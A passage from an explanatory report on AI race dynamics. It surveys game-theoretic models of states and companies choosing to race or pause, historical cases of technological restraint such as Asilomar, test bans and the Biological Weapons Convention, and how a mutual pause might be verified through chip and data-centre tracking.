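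A state that races gains 0.15 in effective capability but accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/σ)). If only one races, the capability gap shifts by 0.15 in its favour. The risk depends only on whether the winner raced, so it is 15% when both race, compared with 27.75% in the simple game.

Let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues show that a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if C is at least (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1. It will pause even against a racing rival if C is at least (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1. For two equally capable states, q is 0.5, and the formulas give these thresholds:

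| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | A joint pause is stable if C is above | Each pauses whatever the rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call *Preemption*. Between the two thresholds, in the region they call *Trust*, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. Above the second threshold, in *Safe Harmony*, both states pause.

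Trust matters over a much wider range than in the simple game because pausing alone achieves less. In the simple game, a country that drops out of a two-way race cuts the risk from 27.75% to 15%. In the first row of the table, a state that drops out cuts the risk only from 15% to 12.3%, because its rival keeps racing and will probably win anyway. Dropping out also lowers the state's own chance of winning from 50% to 18%.

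*Subversion*, the fourth situation, requires a clear leader. Suppose the gap is 0.2, with W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1. The leader would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the leader still wins 62% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to 5.7%. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the lower risk is worth the lower chance of winning, so the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races because racing against a pausing leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If C is below this range, both states race, and if it is above, both pause.

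Subversion supports part of Schmidt's warning that an American pause would benefit China, since the leader's restraint gives the laggard an opening. The leader knows this but still pauses because it cares more about lowering the risk of catastrophe than about the victories it gives up. Expecting a rival to keep going is therefore not always a sufficient reason to race.

### How far the assumptions drive the result

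The pause that Roussel and colleagues model is milder than a halt. They describe it as a temporary stop to maximise safety, and their formulas treat it as a modest loss of speed that removes all the danger. When both states pause, one still wins the race, but more safely. The model is therefore better evidence for pacing, or for a pause that ends in safe development, than for an indefinite halt.

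Their 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5%. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% to cover a wider set of disasters, including permanent loss of control. But these surveys cover advanced AI in general, so they don't measure how much danger racing adds or how much of it a pause would remove.

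The simple game is very sensitive to r, the risk each racer brings. Racing against a pausing rival is the better choice when C is below 1/(2r) − 1. This threshold is 2.33 at a 15% risk, 9 at 5% and 49 at 1%, so a government that thinks disaster is very unlikely will race unless it regards a catastrophe as vastly worse than defeat. The threshold also depends on whether a pause works. If a joint pause still left a 5% risk, the threshold at a 15% racing risk would rise to 3.75.

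In Roussel and colleagues' model, lowering the risk of racing has a limited effect on the threshold for a stable joint pause. With equal states, W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, the threshold is 2.9 at a 5% risk and can never exceed 4. The effect is limited because the model uses one number for both the risk of racing and the speed gained by it, so lowering the risk also lowers the gain in speed. If a country could gain a lot of speed at little risk, for example by buying more chips, the case for racing would be stronger than the model implies.

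Roussel and colleagues justify having only two players by noting that a few places hold most of the computing power and talent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a similar model of a race between the United States and China, cautions that private companies and smaller states may also be players. Treating each country as one player also hides its internal politics. A president facing an election in two years may care more about a visible lead than about a danger that might arrive later.

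The model also depends on what governments believe C to be, whatever its true value. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the AI safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. The summit and the institutes show that governments took an interest in the risks, but attending a summit is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. By September 2026, President Trump was rejecting calls for a slowdown.

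The two governments may also estimate C differently. In the simple game, if one puts C at 5 and the other at 1, the first pauses and the second races, each regardless of what the other does. Pausing removes the first government's contribution to the risk but not its rival's, so the first has good reason to share its evidence of danger with the second. A joint pause is stable only if both put C above 2.33.

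### What rivals know about each other

Many of these ideas go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each of several teams has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster. Each team's payoff is 0 if there is a disaster, 1 if its own AI succeeds, and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e measures enmity between the teams.

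Enmity in the model ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Maximum enmity therefore corresponds to setting C to 0 in the simple game. Roussel and colleagues added the possibility that the harm from losing control exceeds the value of winning, so in their model even a state that would gain nothing from a rival's safe victory can fear a catastrophe much more than defeat.

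Their most surprising finding is that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with maximum enmity, whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each also knows the other's. A team that discovers a rival close behind it has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

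Emery-Xu, Park and Trager qualified this by adding luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023). They call a race *decisive* if a small lead almost guarantees victory, which corresponds to low uncertainty in Roussel and colleagues' model. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, but making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, openness reduces risk overall, because rivals who discover they are far apart compete less.

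Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the space race. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States had underestimated its rival and not made speed a priority. The launch showed that the two countries were closely matched, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. Secrecy can also cause a race. In the late 1950s, American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and they built quickly to catch up. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles, compared with their own 40.

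Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that states take more risks when the loser's carelessness, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster, because each state's own caution then protects it less.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, as the laggard does in Subversion. Players also responded to what their opponent had done before. Volunteers in a game have much less to lose than governments, however. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical model of states, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

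### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust game. They start from two beliefs held by people who favour racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, a rival about to lose might attack the leader's data centres. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to its own country if people lost control of it. Even if people kept control, the few who commanded it could overthrow their own democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer not to build superintelligence if it believed its rival wouldn't.

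They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for joint restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so they think imperfect verification could work. In the simple game, the threshold was 63% when C was 2.5, so the conclusion depends on joint restraint being far better than racing alone.

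Katzke and Futerman assume that the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage. Such an advantage would make racing more dangerous, but it would also make winning more valuable and losing more frightening, which supports the case for racing. Listing the dangers doesn't establish which effect is larger.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, and acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x) × (A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c and a trust game if it is less.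 For example, if x is 0.2 and the gap between A and B is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 0.3 and a trust game when c is above it.

In this model, pausing never becomes dominant, however great the harm, because one accelerating country already imposes the full harm on both and its rival gains no safety by holding back. The same would be true in the simple game if two racers together brought only a 15% risk. Whether fear alone would lead a country to stop therefore depends on how much danger it would remove by stopping on its own.

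Countries also make these choices repeatedly, which can help sustain restraint. Abraham and colleagues consider an agreement in which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This threat can sustain the agreement if restraint brings better returns than a joint race before artificial general intelligence arrives, and if its arrival is unlikely in any one period. A country that wins at once can't be punished in later rounds, so the threat weakens as artificial general intelligence gets closer, which is an argument for reaching an agreement early.

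The same two stable outcomes, a mutual pause and mutual racing, appear in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an agreement between two AI powers. *Who's Driving?* (2025) adds a reason for optimism: shared investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part. If that is right, each developer that joins makes joining more attractive to the next.

### Whether winning is decisive

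The case for racing is weaker if the winner can't dominate the loser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country with far better AI than its rivals might overwhelm them, but one only slightly ahead might not. Followers can copy a leader's models by training on their answers, or steal them, since AI companies can't yet keep out the most capable state hackers. A rival that sees defeat coming can also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

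Some of this would change if AI began to improve itself quickly, because a small lead could then grow into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, which would leave it with no advantage. But loss of control still wouldn't be certain, and a government might accept the risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their argument as changes to a table of payoffs. In the version they attribute to advocates of racing, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They first lower the payoff when both race to 1 to account for the dangers of racing, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for joint restraint, to reflect doubts about whether winning is decisive. They conclude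 that racing is no longer dominant.

That is true only in the strict sense. With their final numbers, racing is as good as pausing if the rival pauses, and better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival should still race. This would be a real trust game only if the value of racing while the rival pauses fell below 3, which it might, since their numbers are rough.

They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. A country that races makes its rival more likely to race, so believing that a race is inevitable can bring one about. In July 2025 they thought no race to artificial general intelligence was under way yet, citing low government investment and the many models that companies released openly. Huge private investment since then has weakened that claim about companies more than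 about governments.

### Companies and states

Most of these models describe countries, but companies do most of the frontier development. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), based on role-playing games, distinguishes races between companies, between companies with state backing, and between states. In the games, purely commercial races arose especially when governments ignored the risks and let companies act freely.

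A company's stake in a catastrophe differs from a country's because its shareholders can lose no more than their investment, though its executives would suffer like everyone else. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two companies that care only about profit might still slow down. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and once AI gets ahead of it, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits.

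They found three outcomes that resemble those of the simple game. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and when the risk is high, only pacing is. Suppose profits would grow by 4% a year if both companies raced and by 2% if both kept pace with safety research. Pacing is then better for both if racing brings a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 2% a year, although one company may still be tempted to race.

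In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until they release them, because one can build a lead before the other responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information only to see when cutting corners would benefit them. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can keep reacting to each other, so openness lets each match a rival that speeds up, and speeding up gains a company less.

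Companies also outnumber superpowers. In the simple game with six companies, each would expect only a sixth of the prize from a joint pause. A company would gain by breaking the pause if C were below about 4.6, compared with 2.33 for two players. But it would gain by joining a race against five others only if C were below about 0.9, because its chance of winning would be small. A pause among many companies might therefore fail because one or two break it, even if the others would rather stay out of the race. Real companies may not be able to stay out, since a developer with no other business might not survive being left behind.

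*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much companies would gain from a common rule. In an example with three companies, AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming work to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the same share of computing power for research at every company, the process would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. A company that followed the rule alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partway.

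Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the size of the gain is illustrative. Gan attributes most of the excess speed to the contest for commercial leadership, and the rest to companies ignoring the danger they create for others. However, Gan set the strength of that contest to make companies in the model devote half their computing power to research, so the contest's large share of the excess speed is partly a result of that choice.

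Governments can impose such a rule on companies, but no authority can impose one on the United States and China. In the simple game with C at 1, racing dominates because a company gains 0.20 more by racing than by pausing if its rival pauses, and 0.23 more if its rival races. A fine of a quarter of the prize would make pausing better in both cases if inspectors caught every violation. If they caught only half, the fine would have to be about half the prize.

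Without a government rule, companies that agree to slow down together risk violating antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce because such agreements usually harm customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies that working with rivals on safety could lead regulators to act against them, and quotes Anthropic's request for guidance on what the law permits. Sharing the results of safety tests is easier to defend than a joint promise to delay new models. Companies can each decide to slow down after watching what the others do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but trust is harder without explicit promises.

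A government could remove this obstacle by ordering the delay itself or by exempting safety agreements. It could not bind foreign companies in the same way, so its willingness to act may depend on how it sees the race with other states.

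## Technologies that were paused, banned or abandoned

One clear case of people stopping a valuable technology is enough to refute the general claim that such technologies cannot be stopped, but it would take much more evidence to show that restraint is common or would work for AI.

### How researchers choose the cases

Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, collected examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments dropped radioactive "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet. Maas's longer list has about 160 candidates, many of which still need much more analysis.

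Such cases are easy to overlook because a weapon that nobody built may be much less well known than one that was built, such as the hydrogen bomb. Maas adds that when people learn of a cancelled project, they tend to assume it would never have worked, even if officials dropped it because of the danger or a treaty.

The opposite mistake is to count every abandoned project as restraint. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost out partly because Americans saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. A project that ends because of cost or office politics shows that progress isn't automatic, but not that people will give up something they badly want.

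The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, counting a case only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harm to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then pick a promising one to study. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three they had investigated by October 2023: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

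One estimate puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. However, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives a good reason to doubt that these cases show strong temptation. It's unclear who could have collected the money. For example, a company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these lists, because nobody knows how many tempting technologies there were in total. Holding back 160 technologies would be a rate of 16% if there were 1,000, but 0.16% if there were 100,000. Researchers who look for restraint will find more examples of it without learning how often it fails.

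In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, lists technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. She writes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Valuable work can also stall when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. Someone who believes technology is inevitable could answer that penicillin was still developed, but a delay of 11 years might be enough for someone who wants a pause.

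### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. After a microbiologist telephoned to object, Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment. Within two years, new methods made it much easier to produce *recombinant DNA*, which combines DNA from different species.

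In July 1974, Berg and ten other American scientists asked researchers worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside cells. The scientists asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" experiments with other animal DNA, so most biology research continued.

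About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and voted to replace the moratorium with safety rules. The evening before the vote, lawyers had warned that laboratories might face lawsuits and government regulation, which made the scientists more eager to agree on their own rules. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the call for the moratorium.

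The moratorium itself lasted about seven months, but the US National Institutes of Health did not substantially relax the rules that followed until the end of 1978. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the committee that oversaw the rules, estimated that the whole episode delayed research by two or three years at most. His estimate appears in a foreword to a later memoir by Fredrickson, who had run the institutes at the time. Fredrickson pointed out that the rules also made it harder to find out how dangerous the experiments were. AI Impacts describes the same problem in geoengineering, where opponents block experiments partly on the grounds that nobody has shown them to be safe. A pause on AI could do similar damage if it also stopped research into the risks.

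*Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* state that everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this is hard to confirm. But the scientists knew each other, and a secret experiment would have done little for anyone's career until they published it. Later, the government could enforce its rules because it paid for most of the research. When Martin Cline, a doctor in California, used recombinant DNA on two patients in 1980 without permission, the National Institutes of Health imposed penalties that affected his grants for years.

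By 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. Berg doubted that the same method would settle later disputes, because in 1974 the scientists had acted before opposing camps formed and before much money was at stake. Some people already hoped to use bacteria to make drugs, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes, but no large industry yet depended on the work.

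### Nuclear tests and non-proliferation

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1963, after public alarm about radioactive fallout, all three agreed to test only underground. France and China refused to join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China did so until 1980.

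In 1996 the United Nations adopted a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. Although 179 countries have ratified it, it is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first (Kommersant, *Договор, не испытанный временем*, 2026). The United States, Russia and China are among those refusing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Even so, since 1998 only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon, and a worldwide network of sensors detected all six of its tests.

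The United States lost relatively little by stopping full nuclear tests, because it already had data from more than 1,000 tests. Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that if it resumed them, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up. A halt can therefore benefit the leading country, which weakens the argument that whoever stops will fall behind.

But an arrangement that protects the leader may look unfair to everyone else. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) includes the lesson that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China might likewise see an AI pause as unfair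 if it began while American developers were ahead.

The halt on testing is also fragile. In late 2025 President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which they deny. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or tests of the missiles that carry the weapons.

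Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. If each belonged to a different country, roughly three-quarters of those countries stopped. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

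Countries that gave up nuclear weapons often got something in return, such as American military protection or help with nuclear power. No outside power could offer the United States or China comparable protection in exchange for slowing AI. International inspectors checked the civilian nuclear sites of countries that had given up nuclear weapons, but Iraq hid a weapons programme from the inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War.

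### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States gave up fairly little, because germs are unreliable weapons and it kept its nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It came into force in 1975 with no inspectors.

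The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, but soon expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, which included anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

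The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent for an AI agreement, because the Soviet Union signed it and still ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. The programme was easy to hide because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

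The ban had some value despite the Soviet violation. Many countries that could have made biological weapons don't appear to have done so, and the Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage from its cheating. But if the first country to build superintelligence gained such an advantage, 17 years would be far too long to wait for proof of cheating.

### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, some technology writers expected cloned people to follow. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that the magazine WIRED regularly presented human cloning as the future until 2002. One contributor, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called the fear of clones "just another form of racism". Dozens of governments banned human cloning, and no scientist has produced good evidence of a cloned baby.

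People gave up less by not cloning humans than the magazine's predictions suggest. Few parents want a clone, and most infertile couples can use other treatments. Cloned animals often die young or have defects, so a doctor who tried to clone a person would risk terrible publicity.

Editing an embryo's genes is more tempting, because parents could avoid passing on a disease. The child would also pass the changes on to their descendants. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Other scientists condemned the experiment, partly because safer ways to prevent HIV already existed. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

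The rules did not prevent this breach, and the public learned of it only after the twins were born, when a journalist found the clinical trial records and He Jiankui released videos about it. A researcher who cared more about the result than the credit might have kept the work secret.

Grace points out that many countries avoid genetically modifying people, even though they have no agreement to do so and such changes might make a country more competitive. Disapproval and national laws have been enough so far, but the restraint may not last. In 2025 the San Francisco company Preventive raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos.

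### Ozone, mirror bacteria and mistaken races

A technology is much easier to give up if a replacement exists. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. Manufacturers resisted controls for years, but governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls.

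The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer members to adapt. Big producers such as DuPont could sell replacements for the banned chemicals. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned gas were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Governments can also help create a substitute. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal on price.

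More recently, scientists have been trying to stop a technology before it exists. Living things build their proteins and DNA from molecules that have mirror-image forms. A bacterium built entirely from those forms might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards making such bacteria, called on researchers not to build them. They thought it would take at least a decade to learn how. They wanted useful work on individual mirror-image molecules to continue, so researchers would give up little. It is too early to count this as a success, because nobody can make such a bacterium yet.

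Countries sometimes race because they overestimate a rival, as the United States did with the Soviet missile force and the Allies did with Germany's atomic bomb project. Scientists who had fled to Britain and America feared that Germany would build a bomb first. According to Grace, the physicist Leo Szilard and others kept their findings out of journals so that German researchers could not use them. In 1942 Germany gave up on building a bomb during the war, but the Allies did not know this until late 1944. The American project continued anyway, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, resigned over the news.

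Some Soviet officials likewise defended their biological weapons programme by saying that the Americans must have kept one too. Mistaken beliefs like this are a reason to look for evidence before accepting that a rival will never slow down. They also show that a rival may not believe someone who really has stopped.

### How AI compares

| Case | Capable actors | Visibility of the work | Commercial value at the time | Substitutes | Agreement about the danger |
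|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Dozens of laboratories | Fairly high, because scientists wanted to publish | Mostly in the future | Other experiments | Enough among leading scientists |
| Nuclear testing | A few states | High for large explosions | Very low | Old test data and simulations | High for fallout |
| Biological weapons | Many states | Low | None | Other weapons | High |
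| Cloning and heritable editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Low until someone announces a birth | Small | Fertility treatment and embryo screening | Fairly high |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | A limited number of producers | High, because the gases show up in the air | Large | Good | High by the late 1980s |
| Frontier AI | A few developers, mostly in two countries | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not | Very large | Existing and narrower AI, for some uses | Low |

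A pause is easier to achieve because few developers can train frontier models. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the chips are in relatively few large data centres. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting AI development. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it, and anyone who has the finished model can copy it. A pause would therefore work much better before developers train a dangerous model than afterwards.

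Violations of a ban are easier to detect for some technologies than for others. An unauthorised nuclear power station would be obvious long before it was finished, but AI Impacts cautions that it may be hard to tell whether a data centre is training an AI model or updating a search engine.

AI's commercial value and disagreement about its dangers are major obstacles to a pause. Investors and companies expect large profits from AI, whereas testing a bomb offered little profit. CFCs were also valuable, but their makers came to accept that the gases did harm. AI developers and researchers still disagree about whether more capable models will be dangerous at all.

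Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, makes the strongest argument that AI is different. It says people can give up nuclear power because they have coal and gas, but will always develop a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage. The cases above mostly fit this. The great powers stopped testing nuclear weapons but kept them, Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept missiles, and chemical companies gave up one product to sell another. AI also makes money at every stage of development. Maas, who is more hopeful about restraint, accepts that the lack of profitable uses during development helped people abandon some earlier technologies.

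An AI pause may also have to work better than these agreements did, because a single superintelligence built in secret might be a catastrophe for the world. Efforts to limit nuclear weapons continued after North Korea built a bomb, and the rules on embryo editing remained in place after He's experiment, because neither breach was catastrophic on that scale.

Drago objects that Mechanize's rule is impossible to disprove, because its supporters can say that anything people gave up wasn't decisive. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't provide an example of a great power giving up something like AI. The countries that abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are the closest examples, since the bomb was decisive and most could not be sure of winning a war without it. But most were not great powers, and many had a stronger ally to protect them.

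A better reply is that developers in a pause would keep their existing models, just as the nuclear powers kept their bombs, and would give up only more capable ones. Grace argues that a new model is worthless to its makers if it would probably escape their control and destroy them, however profitable the current one is. On this view, the commercial pressure to build it exists only because people expect to stay in control, and much of that pressure would disappear if developers and governments agreed that they would lose control.

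Nobody knows which model would be dangerous, which weakens this reply. The next model may well be safe and profitable, so a developer can reasonably build it and then face the same choice again. Agreement might come only after an accident. AI Impacts found that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster years later, but that the public's reaction to an accident is hard to predict or steer.

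Waiting for such agreement can let a technology become entrenched. When scientists called for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, too few politicians shared their fears, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. By the time most people saw the danger, governments had built their defence plans around the bomb.

With AI, delay would also increase the number of groups that have to agree. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take about 11,000 of the same chips in two years at the slower rate, and 28 at the faster one.

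## Verification studies: whether a mutual pause could be checked and how long it would hold

A large AI training run is harder to hide than the Soviet biological weapons programme was. It needs thousands of specialised chips, a building, a steady supply of electricity, cooling equipment and people with rare skills. Inspectors checking a pause could look for any of these, but a small project leaves far fewer traces.

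Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into three jobs: following new chips from the factory to a known data centre, finding the chips that people already own, and making sure that nobody misuses the chips in known data centres. They expect finding existing chips to become impossible first, as developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips.

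### Chips, buildings and electricity

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factories, and governments could close a factory whose operator refused to cooperate. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

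Existing chips are a bigger problem. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Further work could probably reduce the remaining 4.5 million to roughly a million. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located data centres holding just 15% of the chips, although it had looked only for large sites.

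Researchers measure a data centre's size in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and uses cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. A program that looks for data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

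Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw about the same power day and night.

The table below adds rough estimates of how long a site of each size would take to train a smaller and a larger model, assuming that its chips run at half their top speed. The smaller model takes 10^24 arithmetic operations, the limit in a draft agreement described below. The larger one takes 10^26, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

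| Site, in H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations | Visibility if nobody tries to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | High |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 8 months | Fairly high, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6 years | Low, because it resembles other buildings |
| 100 | 8 months | 64 years | Almost none |

A site that satellites would probably miss could therefore train past the 10^24 limit in about three weeks, so an agreement with a limit that low has to rely on accounting for chips. Training a model at today's frontier takes a larger site or much more time, and an eight-month project has more chances to leak.

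Chips are harder to detect when a government deliberately hides them. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult. Their estimate of what satellites can find comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

### Declared data centres and their staff

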